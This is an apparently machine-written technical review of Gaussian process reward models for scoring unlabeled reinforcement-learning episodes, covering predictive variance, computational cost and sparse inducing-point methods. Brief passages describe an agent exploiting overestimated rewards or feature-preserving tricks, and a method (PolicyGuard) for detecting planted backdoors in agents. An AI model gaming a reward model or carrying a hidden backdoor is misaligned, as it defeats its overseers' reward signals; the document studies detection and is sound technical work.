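# Sparse and random-feature Gaussian processes for scoring many unlabeled episodes

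## Scoring unlabeled episodes with a Gaussian process, and what it costs

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians use one to estimate an unknown function from a limited number of noisy measurements, and every estimate comes with a variance. Gaussian processes are useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, but an expert who watches the agent can score its behavior. A Gaussian process fitted to a few such scores predicts the reward for behavior the expert never watched, and its variance should be large wherever the scores provide little information.

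Suppose an agent has attempted a task 100,200 times. Each attempt is an episode of 1,000 steps, where a step is one situation the agent faced and the action it took. An expert has scored 200 episodes, and the other 100,000 form the unlabeled pool. At ten minutes per episode, the expert has spent about 33 hours, and scoring the pool would take another 16,700, about eight years of full-time work. So a model has to score the pool, and whoever uses its scores needs to know which ones have almost no evidence behind them, since some episodes in the pool may resemble none of the 200. If the model scores such an episode too high and a training procedure rewards the agent for it, the agent will learn to repeat the behavior that earned the score.

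Each episode first has to be turned into numbers. The simplest way is to use one feature vector per episode, containing, for example, the distance covered, the energy spent, the largest force on a gripper, or an embedding of a transcript (a vector that a neural network computes from text). The alternative is to keep a separate vector for each of the 1,000 steps. The theory is nearly the same for both, but using a vector per step takes many orders of magnitude more computation.

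### Gaussian process regression

Write $f(x)$ for the reward of an episode whose feature vector is $x$. A Gaussian process treats $f$ as random and assumes that its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two functions then determine everything. The mean function gives the expected reward at each input before any label arrives; most people subtract the average score from the labels and set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the rewards at two inputs, also before any label arrives. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel,

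$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the reward at any one input before the expert has scored anything. The length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation between two episodes' rewards falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for episodes one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.011 at three.

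An expert who scores the same episode on a Monday and again on a Friday will often give two different numbers. The model therefore writes the score of episode $i$ as $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and Gaussian with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the $200 \times 200$ matrix of kernel values between labeled episodes, $k_*$ the column of 200 kernel values between a new episode $x_*$ and the labeled ones, and $y$ the column of scores. The reward of the new episode then has a Gaussian distribution with mean and variance

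$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$s^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the expert's scores. The variance is its value before labeling minus the part the labels explain. Both formulas are exact for the model as stated. *When Gaussian Process Meets Big Data* (Liu, Ong and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods for large data sets, adds $\sigma_n^2$ to the variance when the target is a new score from the expert rather than $f$ itself. Below, "predictive variance" means $s^2$ without this noise term, because more labels can reduce $s^2$ but not the noise in the expert's scores.

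*Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, gives an example that predicts a signal's value at time 2 from its known, noiseless values at times 0, 1 and 2.5. With the kernel $\exp(-(t-t')^2)$, the prediction is $-0.104$ times the first value plus 0.328 times the second plus 0.744 times the third, and the variance drops from 1 to 0.30. If the times are instead the positions of three labeled episodes along a single feature, the same calculation scores an unlabeled episode at position 2. If we extend the example by moving the unlabeled episode farther from the labeled ones, the variance rises to 0.99 at position 4 and to within about two parts in a hundred billion of 1 at position 6.

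The kernel's settings have to come from somewhere. Most users choose $\sigma_f^2$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_n^2$ by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed scores once it has averaged over all possible functions:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2 I\rvert - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term rewards settings that fit the scores, and the second penalizes settings flexible enough to fit anything. An optimizer evaluates this expression dozens or hundreds of times and must factorize the matrix again each time, which is slow when the matrix is large.

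### Why the variance works as a warning

A far episode is one whose kernel value with every labeled episode is close to zero. All entries of $k_*$ are then close to zero, so the subtracted term in the variance formula nearly vanishes and the variance is close to $k(x_*,x_*)$, which equals $\sigma_f^2$ for the squared exponential kernel. The mean also returns to its prior value, zero. A predicted reward of zero can therefore mean either that the expert scored a dozen similar episodes and found them average, or that nobody has scored anything similar. The predictive variance distinguishes the two cases because it is small in the first and close to $\sigma_f^2$ in the second. The ratio $s^2/\sigma_f^2$, the fraction of the prior variance that remains after using the labels, is convenient to report beside every score.

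The more labels there are, the closer to zero the kernel values must be for the variance to stay near its prior value, because many small correlations add up. Suppose the kernel value between the new episode and each labeled one is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$. Because $K$ has no negative eigenvalues, the labels can lower the variance by at most $n\epsilon^2\sigma_f^4/\sigma_n^2$, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. With 200 labels, $\epsilon = 0.01$, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, this bound is 0.2, so the labels could remove up to a fifth of the prior variance. If the labeled episodes are uncorrelated with one another, the actual reduction is only about 0.018. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound falls to 0.002, which is negligible.

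An exact Gaussian process can still fail to warn, and in four ways that have nothing to do with approximation.

For predictions to return to the prior far from the data, the kernel has to decay with distance. Stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs, mostly do, but at different rates. At a distance of three length scales, the squared exponential correlation is 0.011, while two rougher members of the Matérn family still have correlations of 0.034 and 0.050. Waxman and colleagues also plot a stationary kernel designed to continue a repeating pattern, and it keeps extrapolating where the others have returned to the prior. That helps with a seasonal signal but is dangerous in a reward model. With a linear kernel, the inner product of two feature vectors, the predictive standard deviation grows in proportion to the length of the feature vector, without limit.

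A bad length scale does more damage than a bad kernel family. An episode three length scales from its nearest labeled neighbor has a correlation of 0.011 with it. If the fit doubles $\ell$, the correlation rises to 0.32, and the model treats the two episodes as moderately similar. Two hundred noisy scores may not pin $\ell$ down well, particularly when the expert scored episodes that are all alike and gave them similar marks. Such flat scores are consistent with a very long length scale, under which the whole pool correlates strongly with the labeled episodes.

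The variance also depends only on the episode's features. If the agent finds a trick that leaves the recorded features unchanged, the kernel value with the labeled episodes stays high and the variance stays low. For example, if the features contain only forces, a gripper that holds the box upside down with the right force has the same features as a correct grasp.

The scores do not appear in the variance formula, so two experts who disagree about the same 200 episodes produce the same predictive variance everywhere, as long as the kernel settings and noise estimate stay fixed. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to model where a language model's database queries are correct. Its labels influence which example comes next only through the kernel settings and noise estimates, which are refit between rounds, so the paper describes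 its procedure as a sequential experimental design and not as uncertainty sampling that adapts to the labels. A high variance means that the expert has not scored anything nearby, and the variance does not measure whether nearby scores make sense.

### Reward models from a handful of ratings

Gaussian processes were used as reward functions more than a decade before the current interest in language-model agents. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) inferred a reward from a decision maker's observed choices. Earlier methods had assumed that the reward was a linear combination of hand-picked features. Qiao and Beling instead put a Gaussian process prior on the reward and turned each observed choice into a set of preferences for the chosen action over the others. Their evidence was two small numerical experiments.

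*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) is the closest work to the running case. A five-fingered robot hand on an arm had to learn to grasp a small weighted cardboard box. A human expert rated some of the attempts between −1000 and 1000, and a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel predicted the rating of each attempt from its fingertip forces. The learning algorithm trained on the predicted ratings. The system requested a new expert rating only when the predictive standard deviation at a promising attempt exceeded a set multiple of the noise standard deviation. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each, with 6, 12 and 27 expert ratings.

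In the trial with 27 queries, the outer joint of the thumb broke, the old grasp stopped working, and the robot began to try others. The forces moved into a region where the expert had rated nothing, so the variance rose, as the formula predicts, and the number of queries jumped. The variance served as a warning even though no one had programmed the system to detect a broken thumb. This was only one hardware failure on one robot, with a handful of force features, and the researchers themselves were the experts. In a further trial, the team reused the ratings from the first trial on a new object, a pestle, and allowed no new queries. The robot learned to grasp that too, but the pestle was similar enough in size to call for similar fingertip forces, so this result shows generalization within the region the expert had already rated.

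*Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), the journal version, applied the same model to a real pendulum that a robot had to swing upright. All three trials succeeded, with about eight ratings on average. The 2014 variance formula leaves out the noise and the 2015 formula includes it. This matters to anyone copying the method, because both papers compare the resulting standard deviation with the noise standard deviation to decide when to query. In simulation, performance held for thresholds up to 1.3. At 1.3, the method queries when the model's own uncertainty exceeds 1.3 noise standard deviations if the variance leaves out the noise, or 0.83 if it includes the noise.

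Later work also used small data sets but collected different kinds of feedback. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, fitted a Gaussian process reward to people's preferences between behaviors and actively chose the comparisons. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) used simulated users to compare a Gaussian process model of human reward with a linear one. The Gaussian process kept improving with more queries, while the linear model's error in predicting preferences leveled off above 10 percent. The study's active method needed 545 fewer queries than random selection, which would have saved about 18 hours of experiments with people at two minutes a query.

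Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind project, also use a Gaussian process to model a generative model's score on each test input, and estimate the average over a whole benchmark from a few evaluated inputs. They report estimates within one percent of the true average from 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods, often from between 1 and 27 inputs. *ProEval* can use so few because it learns its mean and kernel from the scores that other models received earlier. It gives no estimate when it finds too few earlier models that behave like the one under test. An expert who scores a new kind of agent for the first time has no earlier scores to learn from.

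The matrix $K$ was never larger than about 30 by 30 in the robot experiments. Factoring a matrix of that size takes fewer than 10,000 multiplications and additions.

### Counting the cost

The slow step in the exact formulas is inverting the matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$. Instead of inverting it directly, software computes a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix whose product with its own transpose gives back the original, and then solves triangular systems. According to Liu and colleagues, the factorization takes time proportional to $n^3$, after which each new mean takes time proportional to $n$ and each new variance time proportional to $n^2$. The matrix takes memory proportional to $n^2$. The counts below are original arithmetic for the running case, not published benchmarks. They use the standard $n^3/3$ operations for a Cholesky factor, $n^2$ for a variance and 8 bytes for a number. Any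 times assume a machine that sustains $10^{12}$ operations a second.

| What the expert scores and what the user wants | Matrix to factor | Memory | Factorization | Scoring the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score and one vector per episode | 200 × 200 | 0.32 MB | 2.7 × 10⁶ operations | 4 × 10⁹ operations |
| A score on every step | 200,000 × 200,000 | 320 GB | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations | 4 × 10¹⁸ operations |
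| Episode totals, with a reward for each step | 200 × 200 | 0.32 MB | 2.7 × 10⁶ operations, after 2 × 10¹⁰ kernel values | 2 × 10¹³ kernel values |
| One score per episode, joint covariance of the pool | 100,000 × 100,000 | 80 GB | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations | one joint calculation |

**One vector and one score per episode.** The factorization takes about 2.7 million operations, and each new variance about 40,000. Computing variances for the whole pool of 100,000 episodes takes four billion operations, a small fraction of a second on the assumed machine. An optimizer can try several hundred kernel settings without a noticeable delay. Scoring time grows in proportion to the size of the pool, so ten million episodes would still be easy. A sparse approximation is unnecessary here because the 100,000 episodes are predictions to make, not labels to fit.

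**A score on every step.** Experts rarely mark a thousand steps one by one, but steps also get labels when a person marks spans of a recording as good or bad, or when a program issues a reward at each step. The 200 episodes now carry 200,000 labels. The matrix has 40 billion entries and fills 320 GB, and factorizing it takes about $2.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 45 minutes on the assumed machine if it has enough memory. That is acceptable once, but a hundred evaluations of the marginal likelihood would take three days. Computing the variances takes even longer, 46 days, because each of the hundred million steps in the pool requires 40 billion operations.

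In *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025) study a learner whose Gaussian process models the reward and the next state together. It uses every step of every episode, so the number of data points is the number of episodes times their length. Modeling the outputs jointly also multiplies the number of rows in the covariance matrix by the number of outputs. They prove a bound on how much reward the learner forgoes and test it in controlled experiments.

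However, consecutive steps resemble each other, so 200,000 step labels provide far less information about the reward than 200,000 independent labels would. The function values at a small set of inputs, called inducing points, can therefore summarize all the labels.

**Episode totals.** Often the expert gives one score for the whole episode, while the user wants a reward for each step, for instance to tell the agent which of its 1,000 actions earned the score. The natural model writes the expert's score as a sum, $y_i = \sum_t f(x_{it}) + \varepsilon_i$, where $x_{it}$ is the vector of step $t$ in episode $i$. Sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the exact formulas survive. The covariance between two episode totals replaces the kernel value between two episodes:

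$$C_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{1000}\sum_{s=1}^{1000} k(x_{it}, x_{js}).$$

The matrix to factor is again 200 by 200, but each entry sums a million kernel values. With symmetry, the matrix needs about $2 \times 10^{10}$ kernel values, and the covariances between 100,000 pool episodes and 200 labeled ones need $2 \times 10^{13}$. Each kernel value on 100 features takes roughly 300 operations, so trying a new length scale takes about six seconds and a pass over the pool takes about 100 minutes. Both times are tolerable, but they would be less so with a second feature set to try, or with episodes ten times longer, which would multiply the work by a hundred.

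The variance of an episode's total shows whether the episode is far from the labels only when compared with that episode's own prior variance, $C_{ii}$, which is its variance before any label arrives. This prior variance differs between episodes. It is 1,000 times $\sigma_f^2$ if the steps of an episode are uncorrelated, and close to a million times $\sigma_f^2$ if they are all nearly identical, so an agent that stands still for the whole episode has a far larger prior variance than one that wanders.

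*PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the additive model to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker has planted in an agent and can trigger. Its Gaussian process takes the state-action pairs of many episodes as inputs and predicts each episode's final reward. To check a suspicious step, the method substitutes that step's state and action into previously collected episodes, computes the variance there in each one, and averages the middle half of these variances. Unusually high uncertainty at the step is evidence of a backdoor. *PolicyGuard* fits the model through a lower bound on the marginal likelihood instead of the exact formulas.

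If the kernel is an inner product of finite feature vectors, the double sum for the covariance of two totals reduces to the inner product of two summed feature vectors. Each episode then needs only one pass over its own 1,000 steps. Random Fourier features allow the same saving for stationary kernels by approximating them with such an inner product.

A joint covariance over the pool shows whether the errors in predicted rewards are correlated, which separate variances for each episode do not. Suppose every predicted reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the average over 100,000 episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.003. If they all come from one shared misjudgment, the average still has a standard deviation of 1. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty of a benchmark average from the sum of the posterior covariance over all pairs of test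 inputs.

An average needs only that sum, which a program can accumulate piece by piece without storing the matrix. Drawing complete reward functions that agree with the labels, to see how a decision changes from one draw to the next, is harder because the direct method stores and factors the joint covariance matrix of all 100,000 episodes. That takes 80 GB and about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or between five and six minutes on the assumed machine. Memory is again a bigger obstacle than arithmetic, but both grow quickly with the number of episodes. A million episodes would need 8 TB and a thousand times the operations, which is why people developed approximations that sample without this matrix.

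### When an approximation is worth having

A Gaussian process needs no approximation when there are few labels, each episode has one vector and the noise model is Gaussian. This remains true well beyond 200 labels. With 20,000 labels, the kernel matrix takes 3.2 GB, one factorization takes about three seconds on the assumed machine, and 200 evaluations of the marginal likelihood take nine minutes. An expert who spends ten minutes on each score would need 3,300 hours to produce that many labels. When people provide the labels and each episode has one vector, it is usually possible to run the exact model. The exact model should then be used, because every approximation changes the predictive variance, which is the reason for choosing a Gaussian process.

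The counts above make approximation necessary for step labels, episode totals and joint samples over a large pool. There are two other reasons to approximate, one of which applies even to the smallest data sets.

The exact formulas hold only if the noise is Gaussian. It isn't when an expert answers pass or fail, picks the better of two episodes or chooses one of three categories. Waxman and colleagues note that exact inference is then intractable, and that the most common substitute is variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the true posterior. The problem arose in Qiao and Beling's 2012 work with preferences and in every later method that learns from comparisons. It does not depend on the number of labels. For scores on a fine scale, such as the 2,000-point range in the grasping experiments, Gaussian noise is a reasonable description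 of the error and the problem does not arise.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a small Gaussian process to pass-or-fail labels at the scale of language-model training. The Gaussian process uses prompt embeddings to predict the probability $p$ that the model in training will solve each prompt, and the method gives more attempts to prompts where another attempt should most reduce the noise in the training signal. In the paper's analysis, that noise is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. This is the variance of the outcomes, and it can be large even when the Gaussian process is almost certain about $p$. "Variance" in a paper like this one therefore does not measure how far a prompt is from the labeled ones.

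Their method also illustrates the last difficulty, which is that labels keep arriving. The model under training changes with every update, so its success probabilities drift, and each iteration brings new outcomes. With the exact formulas, adding one label to a factored matrix takes time proportional to $n^2$, which is 40,000 operations at 200 labels and 400 million at 20,000. The kernel settings also eventually need refitting, which means repeating the full computation. In models with a fixed number $d$ of features, the update time does not grow with the number of labels. Huang and colleagues use a linear kernel over $d$-dimensional embeddings, which replaces the matrix over labels with a $d \times d$ matrix and takes in each new observation in time proportional to $d^2$. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of update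 to calculate in advance how much the average variance over a pool would fall if the expert scored a given candidate. With fixed features and settings, another label cannot raise this average.

Human experts seldom produce enough labels for this growth to be a problem, but automated judges do. Once a language model has scored 200,000 episodes, the exact matrix takes 320 GB even with one vector per episode.

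## Inducing-point methods and how to fit them

Inducing-point methods use redundancy among labels, such as those on consecutive steps or on episodes from the same policy. They pass all the information in the $n$ labels through the reward's values at $m$ chosen inputs, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

### A low-rank substitute for the kernel matrix

Write $Z$ for the $m$ inducing points and $u$ for the unknown rewards at them. Inducing points are vectors in the same feature space as the episodes, but they need not be episodes that anyone recorded, and an optimizer can move them. Before any label arrives, $u$ is Gaussian with covariance $K_{uu}$, the $m \times m$ matrix of kernel values between inducing points. Let $K_{fu}$ be the $n \times m$ matrix of kernel values between labeled episodes and inducing points, and $K_{uf}$ its transpose. If somebody revealed $u$, the rewards $f$ of the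 labeled episodes would have mean and covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid u] = K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}u, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[f \mid u] = K - Q, \qquad Q = K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}.$$

The kernel matrix $K$ is the sum of $Q$, the covariance explained by the inducing points, and a remainder $R = K - Q$. The diagonal entry $r_i$ of $R$ is the variance that remains at labeled episode $i$ once $u$ is known. With one inducing point, $r_i$ is 63 percent of the signal variance if the episode lies one length scale from it, and 1 percent if the episode lies a tenth of a length scale from it.

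All the methods below keep $Q$ and simplify $R$. This saves work because $Q$ has rank at most $m$, so a standard matrix identity gives

$$(Q + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\left(I - K_{fu}A^{-1}K_{uf}\right), \qquad A = \sigma_n^2K_{uu} + K_{uf}K_{fu}.$$

Only $m \times m$ matrices need factoring, and the largest step is forming $K_{uf}K_{fu}$, which takes $nm^2$ operations. For 200,000 step labels and 1,000 inducing points, that is $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations, or 0.2 seconds on the machine assumed earlier, where the exact factorization took 45 minutes. Storing $K_{fu}$ takes 1.6 GB, compared with 320 GB for the full kernel matrix. Scoring the hundred million steps of the pool takes about two minutes instead of 46 days.

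Liu and colleagues warn that replacing $K$ with $Q$ in the exact variance formula without changing anything else can produce negative variances, because it approximates the covariances among the labels but not their covariances with the new episode.

### What each method does with the remainder

The oldest method, the subset of regressors, sets the remainder to zero everywhere. The reward of any episode is then exactly $k_{xu}K_{uu}^{-1}u$, a weighted sum of $m$ bumps centered on the inducing points. The predictions are

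$$\mu(x_*) = k_{*u}A^{-1}K_{uf}\,y, \qquad s^2(x_*) = \sigma_n^2\,k_{*u}A^{-1}k_{u*}.$$

Far from the inducing points every bump is close to zero, so the variance vanishes exactly where a scorer should warn.

The deterministic training conditional (DTC) sets the remainder to zero only at the labeled episodes. It gives the same mean but adds the new episode's remainder, $k(x_*,x_*) - k_{*u}K_{uu}^{-1}k_{u*}$, to the variance. Liu and colleagues point out that DTC is not a proper Gaussian process. The prior for an episode depends on whether the expert has scored it, since the remainder is zero for scored episodes and positive for those in the pool.

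Both methods choose the kernel settings and the inducing points by maximizing $\log \mathcal{N}(y; 0, Q + \sigma_n^2 I)$, the log density of the scores under a zero-mean Gaussian with covariance $Q + \sigma_n^2 I$. This objective can be much higher than the exact log marginal likelihood. For example, with a single labeled episode with a score of 0, a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and one inducing point so far away that $Q = 0$, the exact log marginal likelihood is −0.97. The DTC objective is 0.23, because with a useless inducing point the assumed model does not let the episode's reward vary at all. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) reports that DTC can grossly overestimate the marginal likelihood, so an optimizer free to move the inducing points may settle on a poor approximation.

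Snelson and Ghahramani's fully independent training conditional (FITC) keeps the diagonal of the remainder. It treats the rewards of the labeled episodes as independent given $u$, each with its correct variance $r_i$, and the objective becomes $\log \mathcal{N}(y; 0, Q + \mathrm{diag}(R) + \sigma_n^2 I)$. A diagonal matrix is easy to invert, so the computation still scales as $nm^2$. In the one-label example FITC gives the exact value, since there are no correlations between labels to ignore. With several labels, $r_i$ acts as extra noise on label $i$, and the fitted noise variance tends to be too low.

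Titsias proposed the variational free energy (VFE) method in 2009. It leaves the model alone and approximates the posterior instead. For any distribution $q(u)$ over the inducing values, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \int q(u)\,p(f\mid u)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid f)\,p(f\mid u)\,p(u)}{p(f\mid u)\,q(u)}\;df\,du.$$

The two factors $p(f \mid u)$ inside the logarithm cancel, and with them goes the only term that needed the inverse of $K$. For Gaussian noise, the expected squared error at label $i$ given $u$ is the squared distance between the score and the conditional mean, plus $r_i$. Integrating over $f$ therefore leaves a Gaussian log density in $u$ minus $\sum_i r_i/(2\sigma_n^2)$. The best $q(u)$ then has a closed form, and substituting it gives

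$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{VFE}} = \log\mathcal{N}(y; 0, Q+\sigma_n^2 I) - \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K-Q).$$

The first part is the DTC objective. The second, the trace term, penalizes the variance that the inducing points leave unexplained at the labeled episodes, and it makes the whole expression a lower bound on the exact log marginal likelihood. In the one-label example the penalty is 5, so the objective falls from 0.23 to −4.77, below the exact value of −0.97. With 200,000 labels and an average $r_i$ of 0.01, the penalty is 10,000, so maximizing the bound strongly favors spreading the inducing points over the labeled episodes. At fixed kernel settings, raising the bound by moving an inducing point always brings the approximate posterior closer to the exact one.

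| Method | Remainder at the labeled episodes | Training objective | One-label example (exact: −0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of regressors, DTC | set to zero | $\log\mathcal{N}(y;0,Q+\sigma_n^2I)$ | 0.23 |
| FITC | diagonal kept | $\log\mathcal{N}(y;0,Q+\mathrm{diag}(R)+\sigma_n^2I)$ | −0.97 |
| VFE | kept, but labels never update it | DTC objective minus $\mathrm{tr}(R)/(2\sigma_n^2)$ | −4.77 |

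VFE predicts exactly as DTC does (Rossi, Heinonen and colleagues, 2021, *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited*). The trace term affects a predicted reward only through the kernel settings, noise variance and inducing points that training selects. FITC and VFE are derived differently, but both can be obtained from power expectation propagation, an algorithm with a continuous setting $\alpha$ (reviewed in Bui and Titsias, 2025, *Sparse Gaussian Processes*). FITC is the case $\alpha = 1$, and VFE is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to 0.

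### Minibatches, pass-or-fail labels and comparisons

Substituting the best $q(u)$ ties all the labels together, so each evaluation of the VFE objective has to read every one of them. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, avoided this by keeping $q(u)$ explicit, as a Gaussian with mean vector $a$ and covariance matrix $S$ that an optimizer adjusts. The result is the stochastic variational Gaussian process (SVGP). Under $q(u)$, the reward of labeled episode $i$ is Gaussian with

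$$\mu_i = k_{iu}K_{uu}^{-1}a, \qquad s_i^2 = r_i + k_{iu}K_{uu}^{-1}S\,K_{uu}^{-1}k_{ui},$$

and the bound is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{N}(f_i;\,\mu_i,\,s_i^2)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid f_i)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\Vert\,p(u)\big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q(u)$ is from the prior and involves only $m \times m$ matrices. The rest is a sum with one term per label, so the sum over a random batch of $b$ labels, multiplied by $n/b$, is an unbiased estimate of the full sum. One training step takes $bm^2 + m^3$ operations, regardless of the total number of labels.

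For Gaussian noise, term $i$ of the sum is $\log\mathcal{N}(y_i;\mu_i,\sigma_n^2) - s_i^2/(2\sigma_n^2)$, where $s_i^2$ includes $r_i$, label $i$'s share of the trace term. The best $S$ is $\sigma_n^2K_{uu}A^{-1}K_{uu}$, and with it the SVGP makes the same predictions as VFE. Minibatches therefore lose no accuracy in principle, but they add about half a million parameters to train when $m$ is 1,000.

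With 200,000 Gaussian labels, minibatching is hardly worthwhile. Twenty thousand minibatch steps with $b = m = 1{,}000$ take about $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, about the same as 200 full evaluations of the VFE objective, and the VFE objective doesn't require training $q(u)$. With 20 million labels, one full evaluation would take 20 seconds and 160 GB of memory, so minibatches make more sense.

Labels that are not Gaussian need the SVGP at any size. Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, extended the bound to success-or-failure labels and ran it on millions of data points. Suppose the probability that an episode passes is a logistic function of its reward. The expectation in the bound then has no closed form, but it is an integral over the single variable $f_i$. Gauss–Hermite quadrature replaces it with a weighted sum at about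 20 fixed points $t_j$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y_i\mid f_i)\big]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\sum_j w_j\,\log p\big(y_i\mid \mu_i+\sqrt2\,s_i\,t_j\big).$$

An episode that passed contributes −0.69 if the model is certain that its reward is zero, and −0.81 if the reward has mean zero and standard deviation 1. This difference causes pass-or-fail labels to lower the variance during training.

Comparisons work the same way. If the probability that a person prefers episode A to episode B depends on $f_A - f_B$, one quadrature per comparison is enough, because that difference is also Gaussian under $q(u)$. Its mean is $\mu_A - \mu_B$, and its variance is $s_A^2 + s_B^2$ minus twice the covariance of the two rewards. An unordered choice among several categories usually needs one function per category, and random sampling replaces quadrature.

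If an expert has marked only 200 episodes as pass or fail, those 200 episodes can be the inducing points. Then $Q = K$, so the remainder is zero, and the only approximation left is that $q(u)$ is Gaussian.

### When the expert scores only the total

When the expert's score is the sum of 1,000 step rewards plus noise, the inducing points stay in the space of steps. The covariance between the total of episode $i$ and the reward at an inducing point is a sum over the episode's steps, so the row $k_{iu}$ becomes

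$$c_i = \sum_{t=1}^{1000}k(x_{it},Z),$$

and $k(x_i,x_i)$ becomes $C_{ii}$, the prior variance of the total. Every formula above then holds as written. The trained $q(u)$ predicts the reward of a single step from $k_{*u}$ and the total of a pool episode from its own row of sums.

Inducing points help here by reducing the number of kernel values to compute. They don't shrink the matrix that needs factoring, because there are 1,000 inducing points and only 200 labels. Each new length scale requires $2 \times 10^8$ values for the rows $c_i$ and $10^8$ for the prior variances, compared with $2 \times 10^{10}$ for the exact covariance matrix. A pass over the pool requires $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ values instead of $2 \times 10^{13}$, cutting the time from about 100 minutes to 45 seconds.

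If some kind of step has no inducing point near it, the model assigns those steps a reward of zero and attributes the expert's score for the episode entirely to its other steps. A large ratio of the episode's remainder, $C_{ii} - c_iK_{uu}^{-1}c_i^\top$, to $C_{ii}$ indicates this problem, and the ratio should be small for every labeled episode. Dropping the trace term to avoid computing $C_{ii}$ would remove the penalty that corrects the problem.

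The closest published parallel is in image classification. In *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, Cortinovis, Aitchison and colleagues (2026) fitted a convolutional Gaussian process. Its function value for an image is a weighted sum over the image's patches, and its inducing points are also patches. They only had to swap the covariances in the standard formulas. On handwritten digits, with 750 inducing points and the standard form of SVGP, the patch model misclassified 1.31 percent of test images, against 1.96 percent for a squared exponential kernel on whole images. These experiments show that the algebra and the optimizer work with sums. However, they used tens of thousands of images, each with a class label, so they don't show that 200 totals are enough to divide the credit among steps.

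### Fitting the model

**Representation.** Each feature should be scaled to mean zero and unit variance over the labeled episodes and the pool together. If only the 200 labeled episodes are used, a feature that never varies among them has a standard deviation of zero, and code that drops constant columns would delete it, even though a new policy is most likely to differ in such a feature. The length scale has to grow with the number of features. Between two unrelated episodes with 100 independent scaled features, the squared distance averages 200, so a length scale of 1 gives a correlation of $e^{-100}$, while a length scale of 10 gives 0.37. When an optimizer starts from a length scale of 1, the gradients are nearly zero, the predicted reward stays at the average score everywhere, and the noise variance rises until it accounts for all the variation in the scores.

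**Kernel.** The usual kernel for feature vectors is the squared exponential with a separate length scale per feature, which lets training discount irrelevant features. When labels are few or similar, training can also discount relevant ones. If the length scale of gripper force grows to fifty times its range, force has almost no effect on the prediction, and an episode with a crushing grip gets nearly the same variance as an otherwise identical one with a gentle grip. Anyone who relies on the variance as a warning should check the fitted length scales and cap any that far exceed their feature's range. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to 2,000 randomly chosen labels gives good starting values. A hundred evaluations of its marginal likelihood take less than a second on the assumed machine.

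**Number of inducing points.** The right number of inducing points, $m$, depends on more than $n$. Cortinovis and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at 1,000 to 2,000 inducing points on a data set with 16,599 labels, but was still improving at 4,000 on another with 40,000 labels. In practice, one can double $m$ until the bound and the held-out error stop improving. Bauer and colleagues proved that adding an inducing point never lowers the VFE bound, so if a larger model converges to a lower bound, the optimizer has failed. With too few inducing points, the fitted noise variance is usually well above the noise estimated from the expert's repeated scores.

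Cortinovis and colleagues chose the inducing points' starting positions with k-means++, which picks cluster centers one at a time and favors inputs far from those already chosen. A random sample of step labels would put many inducing points in the long stretches where the agent does nothing interesting. Training can then move the points, but moving them quickly destabilizes the rest of the optimization. The same paper recommends holding them still for the first iterations and giving them a smaller learning rate afterwards.

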